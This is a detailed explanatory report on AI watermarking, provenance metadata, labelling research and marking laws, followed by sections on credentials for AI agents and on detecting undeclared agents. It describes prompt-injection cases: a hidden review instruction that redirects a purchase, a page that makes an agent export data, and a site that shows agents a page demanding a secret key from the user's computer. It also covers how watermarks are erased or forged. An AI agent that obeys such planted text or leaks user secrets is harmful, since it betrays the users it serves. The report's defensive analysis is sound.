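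With a threshold of 4, the test's formula gives a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, so a shop that checked a million human reviews would wrongly flag about thirty. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the test flags more human text than the formula implies, so the real number would be higher. One reason is that when a text repeats a phrase, the test counts the same coincidence several times.

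The bonus matters most when several words are about equally likely. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is on the green list, a bonus of 2 raises its probability from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Mathematica" a 99.9% probability of being the next word in the title of Newton's book, putting that word on the red list lowers its probability only to 99.3%. A stricter version of the method bans red tokens altogether. It can detect any marked text of 16 tokens or more, but it would ban "Mathematica" half the time.

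### What companies use now

Claude's text watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and holds a knockout tournament between them, rather than giving some tokens a bonus. The watermark key and the preceding few tokens determine which candidate wins each match. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens are the kind that tend to win.

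Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence. Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

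SynthID also marks pictures, video and sound. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a hidden signal that a matching detector is meant to find even after someone crops, compresses or screenshots the file. Google reports more than 180 billion marked items (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

The main metadata standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that supports it attaches a signed note to the file, using the same kind of signature that protected Fernhill's orders. Claude adds such a note to the image files it makes.

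| | Watermark | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the words, pixels or sound | In a note attached to the file |
| What it can show | That a particular company's AI probably took part | Which tool made or edited the file, and when |
| Who can check it | Whoever has access to the detector | Anyone with C2PA software |
| What commonly destroys it | Heavy rewriting | Screenshots, format conversion, some uploads |

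Watermarks and metadata each cover some of the other's weaknesses, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks companies to use both on images, audio and video. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough.

C2PA can also help identify real photographs, because some cameras attach a signed note when they take a picture. This doesn't depend on the cooperation of people who make fakes. But most cameras don't do it yet, so it is still normal for a photograph to have no camera signature.

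### Where marks fail

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. The 200-token review, with 65% green tokens, has a z of 4.2. A 40-token text with the same share of green tokens has a z of only 1.9, which about 3% of human texts would reach. Editing also weakens the signal. If a person rewrites half of the review, it will have about 115 green tokens and a z of 2.1. Computer code and factual passages carry fewer marks because they leave the model fewer choices of token.

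Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase it without badly damaging the content. No watermark can be strong if the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still good, and can make alterations that often preserve quality and can eventually lead to many different acceptable versions. They expect both conditions to become easier to meet as AI improves. They also removed the watermarks of several existing text and image schemes with only minor loss of quality.

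The theorem doesn't rule out watermarks that are inconvenient to remove. Most people who paste AI text into a review won't bother to remove one, so a watermark can still be useful for measuring how much AI text a site receives, though it's much less useful for catching an organised seller of fake reviews. CREATe, a British research centre on copyright, reports that a developer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

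An attacker may also want to add a mark. Researchers have shown that someone who studies enough marked output can learn to imitate some watermarks without the key, and so make human writing look like output from a particular company's AI. C2PA signatures are harder to forge, because the forger needs a private key that C2PA software trusts.

Even a genuine watermark can mislead readers about where a text came from. If Claude translates a witness's handwritten statement, it chooses every word of the translation, so the text carries a watermark even though the testimony is human. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* therefore treats a detected mark as a sign that Claude may have processed the content, not as proof that Claude wrote it. Someone who wanted to discredit a real document could present the mark as that proof.

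It's also hard for outsiders to check whether a company marks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark using only prompts and responses. In ten initial set-ups, a published test never detected one, although Anthropic says the model is marked. Desyatirikov showed on another model that a small change in how the watermark starts up can make this test miss a watermark that is still active.

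A redesigned test found a pattern in Claude Fable 5.1 that was absent from two Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some kinds more than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance. When Anthropic later began marking the other two models, a pattern of the same size appeared in one of them, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. A regulator checking text will probably need the company's detector or its key, whereas aviation regulators can monitor ADS-B with their own receivers.

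A public watermark detector lets anyone check a text, but it also lets an attacker test whether an alteration has changed the result. As of December 2026, Claude's watermark detector was available only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. The camera shop would have to apply for access, and ordinary readers of its reviews can't use the detector.

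### How much AI output carries a mark

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). Only 38% had adequate watermarking, and 8% had adequate labelling of deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures, video or audio that could pass as genuine.

Those figures date from before the EU's marking duty took effect in August 2026, and adoption has grown since. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the EU code that covers marking, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and Stability AI, which make image generators, and xAI, which makes Grok, weren't on the list. A company can comply with the law without signing, so their output may still be marked. Signing is only a promise to mark output, so the number of signatories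 doesn't show how many files carry a working mark.

Text watermarking is less developed than image watermarking. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's efforts focused mainly on images and audio. Anthropic's December list shows text watermarks on 19 Claude models, but on six of the older ones the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

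Readers usually benefit from a mark only if the platform shows it to them. Meta has had a policy of labelling AI content since February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*), but independent tests suggest that platforms in general often fail to show these marks. In 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and only in the description. The same year, the publication Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, and about 30% received a label. Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms may have improved since, but the tests show that a genuine mark can fail to reach readers.

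A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person made something. If half the pictures on a site are AI-made and half of those carry a readable mark, an unmarked picture has a one in three chance of being AI-made. Deliberate fakes are even less likely to carry marks, because the people who make them can choose a generator that doesn't add any.

Each detector also recognises only certain companies' marks. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognises marks from four companies, and Rijo (2026) warns in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a clean result can't prove that a file is human-made. The EU code tries to reduce this problem by requiring signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. According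 to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they could route each query to the right detector, embed a readable pointer in the content, or share one detector. This would save people from trying one detector after another, but it wouldn't help with output that nobody marked.

### How labels change belief in unlabelled content

People may still treat a missing label as reassurance. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this by showing Americans a mix of true and false news headlines in the style of Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings, while another saw warnings on half of the false headlines.

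In the first experiment, with more than 5,000 people, a warning reduced belief in the headline that carried it by about 0.20 standard deviations. It also raised belief in the false headlines without warnings by about 0.06. The second experiment asked about 1,500 people which headlines they would share:

| Group | Would share false headlines with a warning | Would share false headlines without one |
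|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Labels on some false and some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Overall, the warnings still reduced sharing of false headlines. With half of them labelled, people in the second group would have shared about 26% of all the false headlines, down from 29.8%. But if warnings had covered fewer than about 32% of the false headlines and the effects had stayed the same size, sharing would have increased. The side effect would probably shrink if people rarely saw a warning, so 32% is only a rough guide. Labelling true headlines as well removed the side effect, presumably because a headline without a label no longer seemed to have been checked.

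*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some AI images had labels, people found the unlabelled content more authentic. The labels made people doubt the authenticity of the labelled images, as intended, but also made them believe the accompanying claims less, even when those claims were true.

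A 2026 study from CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, found much the same in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But people were more likely to trust false claims without labels, and to doubt true claims with labelled pictures. An AI label shows how a picture was made, but many readers evidently take it as a sign of whether the story is true.

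The effects of labels vary with the kind of content. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. This seems reasonable, because a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a news picture is supposed to be evidence that something happened.

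Distrust also spreads to real pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI image. Many people who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic. Those who believed a picture was AI-made rated the news outlet about ten percentage points lower, whether or not they were right. Labels did little to correct their mistakes.

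### Marking laws and open-weight models

The EU, China and California all now require some AI output to carry marks. They differ most in how they treat open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| | Main duty | In force | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers mark images, audio, video and text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Covers complete systems; only encourages marking in models on their own |
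| China | Services add visible labels and metadata; platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 | Covers services that use the models; no separate duty for publishing one |
| California | Large providers put hidden marks in images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 | From 2027, download sites may not knowingly offer systems that don't add marks |

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect. Under the code, the marking requirement applies to free-form text longer than 200 tokens. A business that publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed, must label it visibly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

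The exemptions limit what the European law can do for agents. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the outputs that need no mark, along with messages that only machines will process. If Ana's agent sends an order straight to the shop's software, the order doesn't need a watermark. The Act also doesn't require a private individual who posts a deepfake on social media to label it, although the company whose tool made the deepfake must mark it.

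A free licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exempt a model published on its own and only encourage its developer to build in marking. A company that turns the model into a product must mark the output, but somebody who runs it at home for private use doesn't have to.

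Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes an early draft of the code that went further, proposing that developers of open-weight models train the marking into the model itself so that it would need no separate watermarking software. When the drafters moved to drop the proposal, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that private use of open weights would carry no obligation at any point. It wanted developers to add the mark during training and people who adapt a model to preserve it where feasible. The final code only encourages marking at the model level.

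WITNESS was right about the gap, but its proposal would have closed only part of it. Further training can weaken a mark built into a model, and anyone determined to avoid marks could keep using a model published before the rule. But many people who run open models never change the defaults, so the proposal would have increased the share of AI output that carries a mark, while doing little about organised disinformation.

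China gives platforms more of the responsibility. They must check uploaded files for marks and label a file as AI-made if its metadata identifies it as such. Without that metadata, the label is "possibly generated" if the user declares the content to be AI-made, or "suspected" if the user doesn't but the platform detects other signs of AI. China also forbids anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels. A home user who runs an open model without offering a public service has no duty to add the hidden mark, but must declare AI-made content when posting it.

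California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and it does not cover text. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the marking function, and must withdraw the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed the function. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to tell users when a file carries standard provenance data. The rule for download sites takes effect on the same date.

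That last rule makes download sites responsible for screening open-weight systems, which the EU's and China's marking rules don't do. It could work fairly well on the few large sites where most people find these models. It can't affect copies already downloaded, and sites outside California's jurisdiction can still offer systems that don't mark their output.

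## What a valid credential does not prove and what it costs the carrier

Even if every AI agent carried an authentic credential and every shop checked it, agents could still do harm in at least four ways, each of which needs its own safeguard. Being recognisable also has drawbacks, which give honest users a reason to avoid it.

### Harm from agents with genuine credentials

Ana's agent reads customer reviews before it buys the €900 camera. One review contains hidden text telling AI agents to send the parcel to another address, and the agent obeys. Fernhill's signature and Ana's permission are both genuine. Corbado, a company that sells login tools, reports a conference talk's explanation of why this is hard to fix. The main threat to ordinary automated software is a stolen credential, which the owner can replace. But an attacker can misdirect an AI agent just by influencing what it reads,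 and replacing the credential does not stop this.

The records may also identify the wrong party. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that uses an employee's access token. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., the log shows the employee making a routine export. An OAuth extension from 2020 lets one token name both the person and the agent acting for them, which would correct the log but wouldn't stop the export.

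Limits on the action can stop it. The company could cap the size of an export, and the shop could ask Ana to confirm any new delivery address. Fernhill can also make its agent harder to hijack. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) recommends splitting an agent in two. One AI model reads web pages but has few permissions, and it passes only structured facts, such as a price, to another model that plans the task. This makes it hard for a hidden instruction to reach the planning model, but it doesn't block a false price.

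Credential theft is a more familiar problem. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) lists the use of another vehicle's key or certificate among the attacks on connected cars. Fernhill can keep its keys in a chip that signs messages without releasing the key, and issue credentials that expire within minutes. Revocation helps once somebody notices the theft. These measures do little if Ana lends her credential to a friend, because she can renew it and approve each purchase herself. The best safeguard is probably to hold her responsible for what the friend buys.

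A valid credential also doesn't prove that its owner's data is true. A V2X radio signs whatever position the car's software supplies. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a compromised car with valid credentials can broadcast a false position, speed or hazard that passes every cryptographic check. A faulty sensor can have the same effect, which is why 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) defines misbehaviour as sending incorrect data, whether wilfully or inadvertently.

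Some false data is much easier to catch than the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests detection on a public dataset of faked messages. Some contain random positions, which a receiver can reject because no car jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second. Others shift the true position by a constant distance, so the false path looks as smooth as the real one. To catch these, the receiver needs evidence the sender doesn't control, such as readings from the receiver's own radar. Investigators likewise used satellite images to expose the tankers' false positions.

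False data can also lead honest users to leave a scheme. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) reports a risk assessment which found that the major risk was drivers switching off their radios after too many false warnings. The assessment found no direct risk to life, because the system would only warn drivers, not control the car. AI agents often act on each other's reports without a person in between, so false data from a genuine source could do them more damage.

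Finally, an agent can do harm while staying within its permissions. Suppose a reseller openly registers 500 agents, and each buys one discounted camera, the most the shop allows per agent. The credentials are all accurate and the orders follow the rules, but Ana finds the camera sold out. The shop could apply the limit to each operator instead, and delay dispatch so it has time to cancel a suspicious batch.

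A credential's permissions may not include the user's own instructions. *AI agents don't need to break in*, by the login software company ZITADEL, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to check first or to stay out of live systems. That instruction exists only in the conversation unless the software that controls access enforces it. If the agent ignores it, the system still receives a valid request with a valid credential.

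### Whether intent matters more than identity

These cases support Reyzelman's view that services need to know an agent's intent more than its identity. The shop can't tell from Fernhill's name that the hijacked order has the wrong address, and knowing the reseller's name doesn't reveal its plan. A public library can let an anonymous agent search its catalogue without much worry. Identity is therefore not enough to make an order safe, and services don't always need it.

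A shop can't observe intent and has to infer it from behaviour. This is easier if the shop can connect today's order with last month's, which requires some form of identity.

The main reply is that identification deters operators even when it can't stop an agent from acting. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has joined a project to give agents a durable identity that shows who is behind them. Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent.

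Suppose attackers hijack 1,000 of Fernhill's orders a year, at a loss of €500 each, and a €200,000 defence would prevent half of them. If shops bear the losses, Fernhill has little reason to buy the defence. But if shops can trace the orders to Fernhill and make it pay, the defence saves Fernhill €250,000 a year. Fernhill, the company best placed to stop the attackers, then has a reason to buy it even if they remain anonymous and undeterred.

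This is a good argument for identifying operators in ordinary commerce, but it is much weaker against an operator that can close down and register again under another name.

### Green beards and copied tags

A scheme might go further and treat the tag itself as a reason to trust its carrier. Evolutionary biologists have long studied this idea through the green-beard gene, which William Hamilton imagined and Richard Dawkins named. *Selfish genetic elements* explains that such a gene must give its carrier a visible label, the ability to recognise that label in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Researchers have since found examples in yeast, slime moulds and fire ants.

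A "green beard", a visible trait that helpers use to recognise each other, is a reliable sign only if those who have it also help. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* describes how, when the beard and the helpful behaviour evolve separately, cheaters with the beard receive help but give none, so they do better than the helpers and spread.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, seemed to find a way around this problem. They simulated 100 simple agents, each with a tag t between 0 and 1 and a tolerance T. In each generation, every agent met three others chosen at random. Agent A helped agent B only if their tags were close enough:

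|t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A

When A helped B, A lost 0.1 points and B gained 1 point. Agents with higher scores left more offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance with occasional random changes. No agent remembered past meetings or knew another's reputation. Even so, over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents helped in 73.6% of meetings.

The cooperation wasn't stable. Every so often, an agent appeared with a common tag but a very low tolerance. Many agents helped it, but it helped few in return, so its offspring took over and helping fell sharply. Those offspring shared a tag and helped one another, so the rate of helping recovered. The rate also depended on the settings. It was 4.3% with two meetings per generation instead of three, and 2.2% when an agent lost 0.6 points each time it helped.

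Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, found that the rules forced much of this cooperation. Tolerance couldn't fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always had to help each other, and up to 97% of the population could share a tag. When Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance fall slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse everyone, helping dropped from 73.6% to 1.48%.

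Riolo and colleagues reproduced this result but disputed the conclusion. They argued that the new version created too many agents that never helped, and that cooperation could still emerge if such agents appeared less often. Cheaters might destroy one group, but another with a different tag could grow in its place. The researchers also accepted that cheaters might invade quickly if tags are easy to copy, whereas an accent is harder to fake. The original criticism seems more relevant to AI agents than this reply, because an operator can always write a program that shows the right tag and never cooperates.

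Agents could compare their decision rules instead of their tags. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that this can sustain cooperation between two players, while tags unrelated to those rules can't. But the camera shop can't inspect Fernhill's program, and Fernhill could show the shop one program and run another.

For a tag to remain trustworthy, faking it must cost more than it gains. Suppose c is the cost of getting the tag, q the expected penalty, g the gain from each fraud, and n the number of frauds before others stop accepting the tag. Faking doesn't pay if:

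c + q > n × g

A fraudster might register a web domain for €10 and gain €300 on each order. If shops block the domain after 20 orders, the fraudster makes nearly €6,000. If shops share complaints fast enough to block it after two, the gain falls to about €600. A €1,000 deposit, which the operator loses if it cheats, would then make the fraud unprofitable. An honest operator gets the deposit back, so the credential costs it little.

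The difference between a signal's burden on honest users and on dishonest ones matters more than the size of the burden. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* found this in a simulation of microbes that signal to each other before cooperating. Lying almost never took hold when producing a basic signal was a burden for liars but not for cooperators.

A fraudster can't copy Fernhill's credential the way a cheater can copy a green beard, because the credential is digitally signed. But the fraudster can get a valid credential under a new name for the price of a domain, so a valid signature alone is a poor reason to cooperate.

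### What the carrier gives away

A credential that lets a shop recognise Ana's agent may also let others track her. Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. If Ana's agent showed the same identifier to a pharmacy, a recruitment site and a landlord, they could combine their records and learn far more about her than any of them knew alone.

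Agents can also reveal purposes that ordinary browsing leaves unclear. Flanagan contrasts a person who visits several airline sites with one who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and leaves time for a job interview their employer mustn't know about. Some proposals would make this worse by requiring agents to declare their intent to every service.

Showing even a permission can cost its owner money. If Ana's agent shows the camera shop that it may spend up to €1,000, the shop has a reason to charge €990. Her card issuer could instead keep the limit secret and confirm only that a payment falls within it.

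A hostile site can also use the identification to choose its victims. Zychlinski built a site that showed people ordinary programming documentation, so a person who checked it would have seen nothing wrong. When the site recognised an AI agent, it showed a different page that required a secret key stored on the user's computer to view the documentation. The attack succeeded every time Zychlinski tested it on Cursor, a coding application, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

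The experiment used one site, one application and three models from 2025, so we can't tell from it how common such attacks are or how well newer models resist them. Sites can recognise many agents without a credential, from traces of automation software, data-centre addresses or unnatural mouse movements. Some companies, including OpenAI, publish details that help sites recognise their agents. Signing requests therefore adds little risk for these agents, but it adds more for an agent that works inside its user's own browser.

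Among other defences, Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their browser details and blend in with human visitors, which is the opposite of what agents do under identification schemes. As a compromise, Ana's agent could browse without identification and present its credential only when it places an order. Security companies could also visit sites both as a person and as an agent and compare the pages.

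These drawbacks give honest people a reason to stay untagged, much as the US Army kept its helicopters from broadcasting on flights it considered sensitive. As more honest callers go untagged, a missing tag becomes weaker evidence of an attacker.

### How V2X hides a car and can still exclude it

V2X engineers faced the tracking problem early, because a car that broadcasts its position ten times a second could reveal where its owner lives and works. Brecht and colleagues describe the American solution, the Security Credential Management System. It gives each car at least 20 pseudonym certificates a week, which contain no name or registration number, and the car switches between them about every five minutes.

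An earlier version gave each certificate its own five-minute slot. A car would have needed more than 300,000 certificates for three years, and over 95% would have expired unused because people drive for less than an hour on an average day. If 20 certificates are valid during the same week instead, a car needs about 1,000 a year. For 300 million vehicles, that is still roughly 300 billion a year, while the largest existing system, for payment cards, issues fewer than ten billion.

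The certificates would give little privacy if one organisation could look up which ones belonged to which car. The design therefore divides the work.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can't see by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | The car's network address | The encrypted request |
| Registration authority | Which car is asking | The finished certificates |
| Certificate issuer | Each certificate | Which car receives it |
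| Two linkage authorities | Half each of the data that links a car's certificates | The other half |
| Misbehaviour authority | Reports of suspicious messages | Whether they concern the same car |

The registration authority also shuffles requests from many cars before passing them on, so the issuer can't guess from their order which ones came from the same car. At least two organisations would have to collude to learn anything useful for tracking a car.

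The same organisations can work together to exclude a car. Suppose a car broadcasts a position three metres to the left of its true one, which seems to put it in the path of oncoming traffic:

1. Approaching cars sound false alarms. Their software saves the suspicious messages and sends encrypted reports through the registration authority, which shuffles them to hide the routes of the cars that sent them.
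2. The misbehaviour authority asks the issuer and one linkage authority whether the reported certificates belong to a single car.
3. If it decides to exclude the car, the registration authority stops giving it new certificates.
4. Each linkage authority releases a secret number for that car, and the misbehaviour authority publishes both on a revocation list.
5. Other cars use the two numbers to work out the car's remaining certificates, and ignore any message signed with them.

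The calculation in the last step runs only forwards in time, so nobody can use the list to trace where the car went in earlier weeks. The misbehaviour authority never learns who owns the car. A list of 10,000 excluded cars takes up about 400 kilobytes.

A car that changes its certificate to protect its privacy can still be tracked. *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) notes that an attacker can follow the car by predicting its path. At 50 km/h, a car moves only 1.4 metres between messages, so a new certificate that appears 1.4 metres further along the road probably belongs to the same car. To prevent this, the car could stop transmitting for five seconds during the change, but it would travel 69 metres without warning anybody. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) stresses that privacy measures must not interfere with safety functions.

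Each car has 20 valid certificates, so an attacker who takes over one car can pose as 20, perhaps to fake a traffic jam. Attackers might also file false reports to get legitimate cars excluded, and an excluded car can return safely only if its radio is set up again from scratch.

The reporting system has had some testing. INTEGRITY Security Services (2020) announced that vehicle and roadside equipment in a trial of its own product had detected misbehaviour, reported it and received an updated revocation list. But the organisations need common rules. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* finds that North American providers have no common published policies for running the system, which slows adoption, whereas the EU sets its policies centrally.

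### What AI agents could borrow

AI agents could use pseudonyms like those in the V2X system fairly easily. That system is complex largely because cars connect to it only occasionally, so they have to store years' worth of certificates and need revocation lists. Brecht and colleagues note that frequent renewal would make those lists unnecessary. Ana's agent is online whenever it shops, so Fernhill could give it a credential that lasts ten minutes and refuse to renew it after a complaint.

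If customers changed pseudonyms as often as cars do, one customer could pose as twenty people and get around a shop's limit of one camera each. It would be better for Ana to have a different lasting pseudonym at each shop. The camera shop could then keep a record of her behaviour without being able to match it with the pharmacy's. OpenID Connect already supports such identifiers. They would protect her less once she orders something, because shops still need a delivery address and she will give many of them the same one.

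Splitting identity records between organisations could also help. Fernhill could know who Ana is while a separate issuer signs her credentials without learning her name, and a court could require them to combine their records after a fraud. This differs from the V2X design, which is meant to exclude cars without identifying anyone. Holding someone accountable for an agent requires a way to identify them, and whoever controls that could abuse it.

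Misbehaviour reports would be the hardest part to copy. A car can check another car's reported position against its radar, but a shop has no such test for an order that looks normal. Shops might also disagree about what counts as misbehaviour, and one could report an agent for comparing prices too efficiently. Someone independent would therefore have to review complaints and hear appeals.

The full V2X system would be excessive for buying a €45 memory card. Short-lived credentials and a separate pseudonym for each shop would provide much of the privacy at a much lower cost. Split issuers and formal investigations make more sense for agents that handle medical records or large payments, where tracking could do serious harm and a wrongly excluded user could lose access to something essential.

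## How many AI agents declare themselves, and how the others are detected

A credential helps the camera shop only if Ana's agent presents one. At the end of 2025, most leading agents had no documented practice of declaring themselves. Websites can try to recognise undeclared agents by their technical traces and behaviour. This works well in laboratory tests, but the published tests involve too few people to show how many customers a shop would turn away by mistake.

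### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) provides the fullest count, describing 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. From 95 candidates, the researchers kept general-purpose products that anyone could use, that could do most of a task alone, and that either attracted a lot of public interest or came from a major company. Of the 30, twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and thirteen were tools that businesses use to build agents.

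Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. They gave developers four weeks to send corrections, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Published, stable identifying text and network addresses | 7 |
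| Identifying text like Chrome's, sent from home or local addresses | 6 |
| Signed web requests | 1 |
| Support for A2A | 6 |
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |

A program identifies itself with a user-agent string, a name it sends with each web request. Programs can send false names, so a site also needs the developer's list of network addresses to check the name. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. All six agents that supported A2A were business platforms, whose developers generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

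The Index records what developers documented, and the researchers did not test how the agents behaved. An agent that always declared itself would still be among the 21 if its developer had never documented this. Publishing an identifier also doesn't prove that a company always uses it. Perplexity publishes names for its automated visitors, but Staufer and colleagues note that Cloudflare reported undeclared Perplexity crawlers.

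The Index gives every product equal weight, so it can't show what share of agent traffic is signed. If ChatGPT Agent made half of all agent visits, half of them could be signed even though only one product in 30 signs. Nobody seems to have published the real share. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a newer but smaller comparison, lists four of its seven agents as not taking part in Web Bot Auth, the request-signing scheme: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern.

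Any count may go out of date quickly. The security company HUMAN estimates that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year (Fortune, 2026).

### Why an agent can look like its user

Suppose Ana shops online using Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that Comet sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The shop doesn't see that exchange. It receives requests from Ana's computer, at her home internet address, and from her account if she has logged in.

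Other agents that run in the user's browser look much the same. PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* reports that Atlas appears to websites as a browser, and that Anthropic's Claude extension appears as Chrome with an extension installed.

An agent that runs in its developer's data centre is easier to recognise because thousands of customers share the same unusual set-up. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent could be identified every time by how it opened an encrypted connection. Agents running on the researchers' own computers, however, often opened connections exactly as an ordinary browser did.

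### What websites can detect

Fingerprinting means collecting many small details about a visitor and comparing them with known patterns. The details fall into four broad classes: the network address, how the visitor's software sets up connections and requests, browser and device characteristics, and behaviour such as typing, scrolling and mouse movement.

Fayolle and colleagues tried to identify visitors using the other three classes of signal, without behaviour. They sent six agents and several older automation tools to websites they had built, visited the sites themselves for comparison, and collected 1,383 visits. A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) identified the type of visitor correctly 60% of the time from the network address, 45% from the encrypted connection, 93% from browser and device details, and 99.3% from all three together.

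Browser details worked less well in Wang and colleagues' tests, partly because three agents produced identical details on the same Mac. Behaviour separated the agents almost perfectly. The researchers had seven agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site, with 1,000 runs per agent, and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also found that behaviour was the most informative type of signal. It identified all the agents and human visitors in that study correctly, while request timing, connection details and request headers were each 77% to 86% accurate on their own.

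Older detectors can miss agents because their designers expected only people and conventional bots. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude operating a Chrome browser. Three of the four human-or-bot detectors they tested classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors identified all the sessions as agents.

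| Study | Agents tested | People used for comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7, with 1,000 runs each | 56 students on their own computers | No errors in the test set |
| Kang and colleagues | 6, with 30 runs each | 30 people using the researchers' laptop | 100% accuracy |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6, with varying numbers of visits | The researchers, on two computers | 99.3% accuracy |
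| Choudhary and colleagues | 1, with 1,025 sessions | A public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs | Every agent session caught |

The comparison groups make some of these results look better than they are. In the last study, the people solved CAPTCHAs while Claude filled in forms and read pages, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell the tasks apart. When all the human visits came from one or two computers, a detector could learn to recognise those computers instead of people in general.

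A shop also needs to know whether a visitor is an AI agent before the visitor places an order. Wang and colleagues' classifier, using all the signals together, came close to its best performance after about a minute. They also tried Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Cloudflare's paid products might do better, but a small shop may well rely on the free ones.

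### Unfamiliar agents, tasks and devices

Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. They measured performance with an F1 score, which counts both missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. When the classifier used behaviour alone, its score fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser details raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97.

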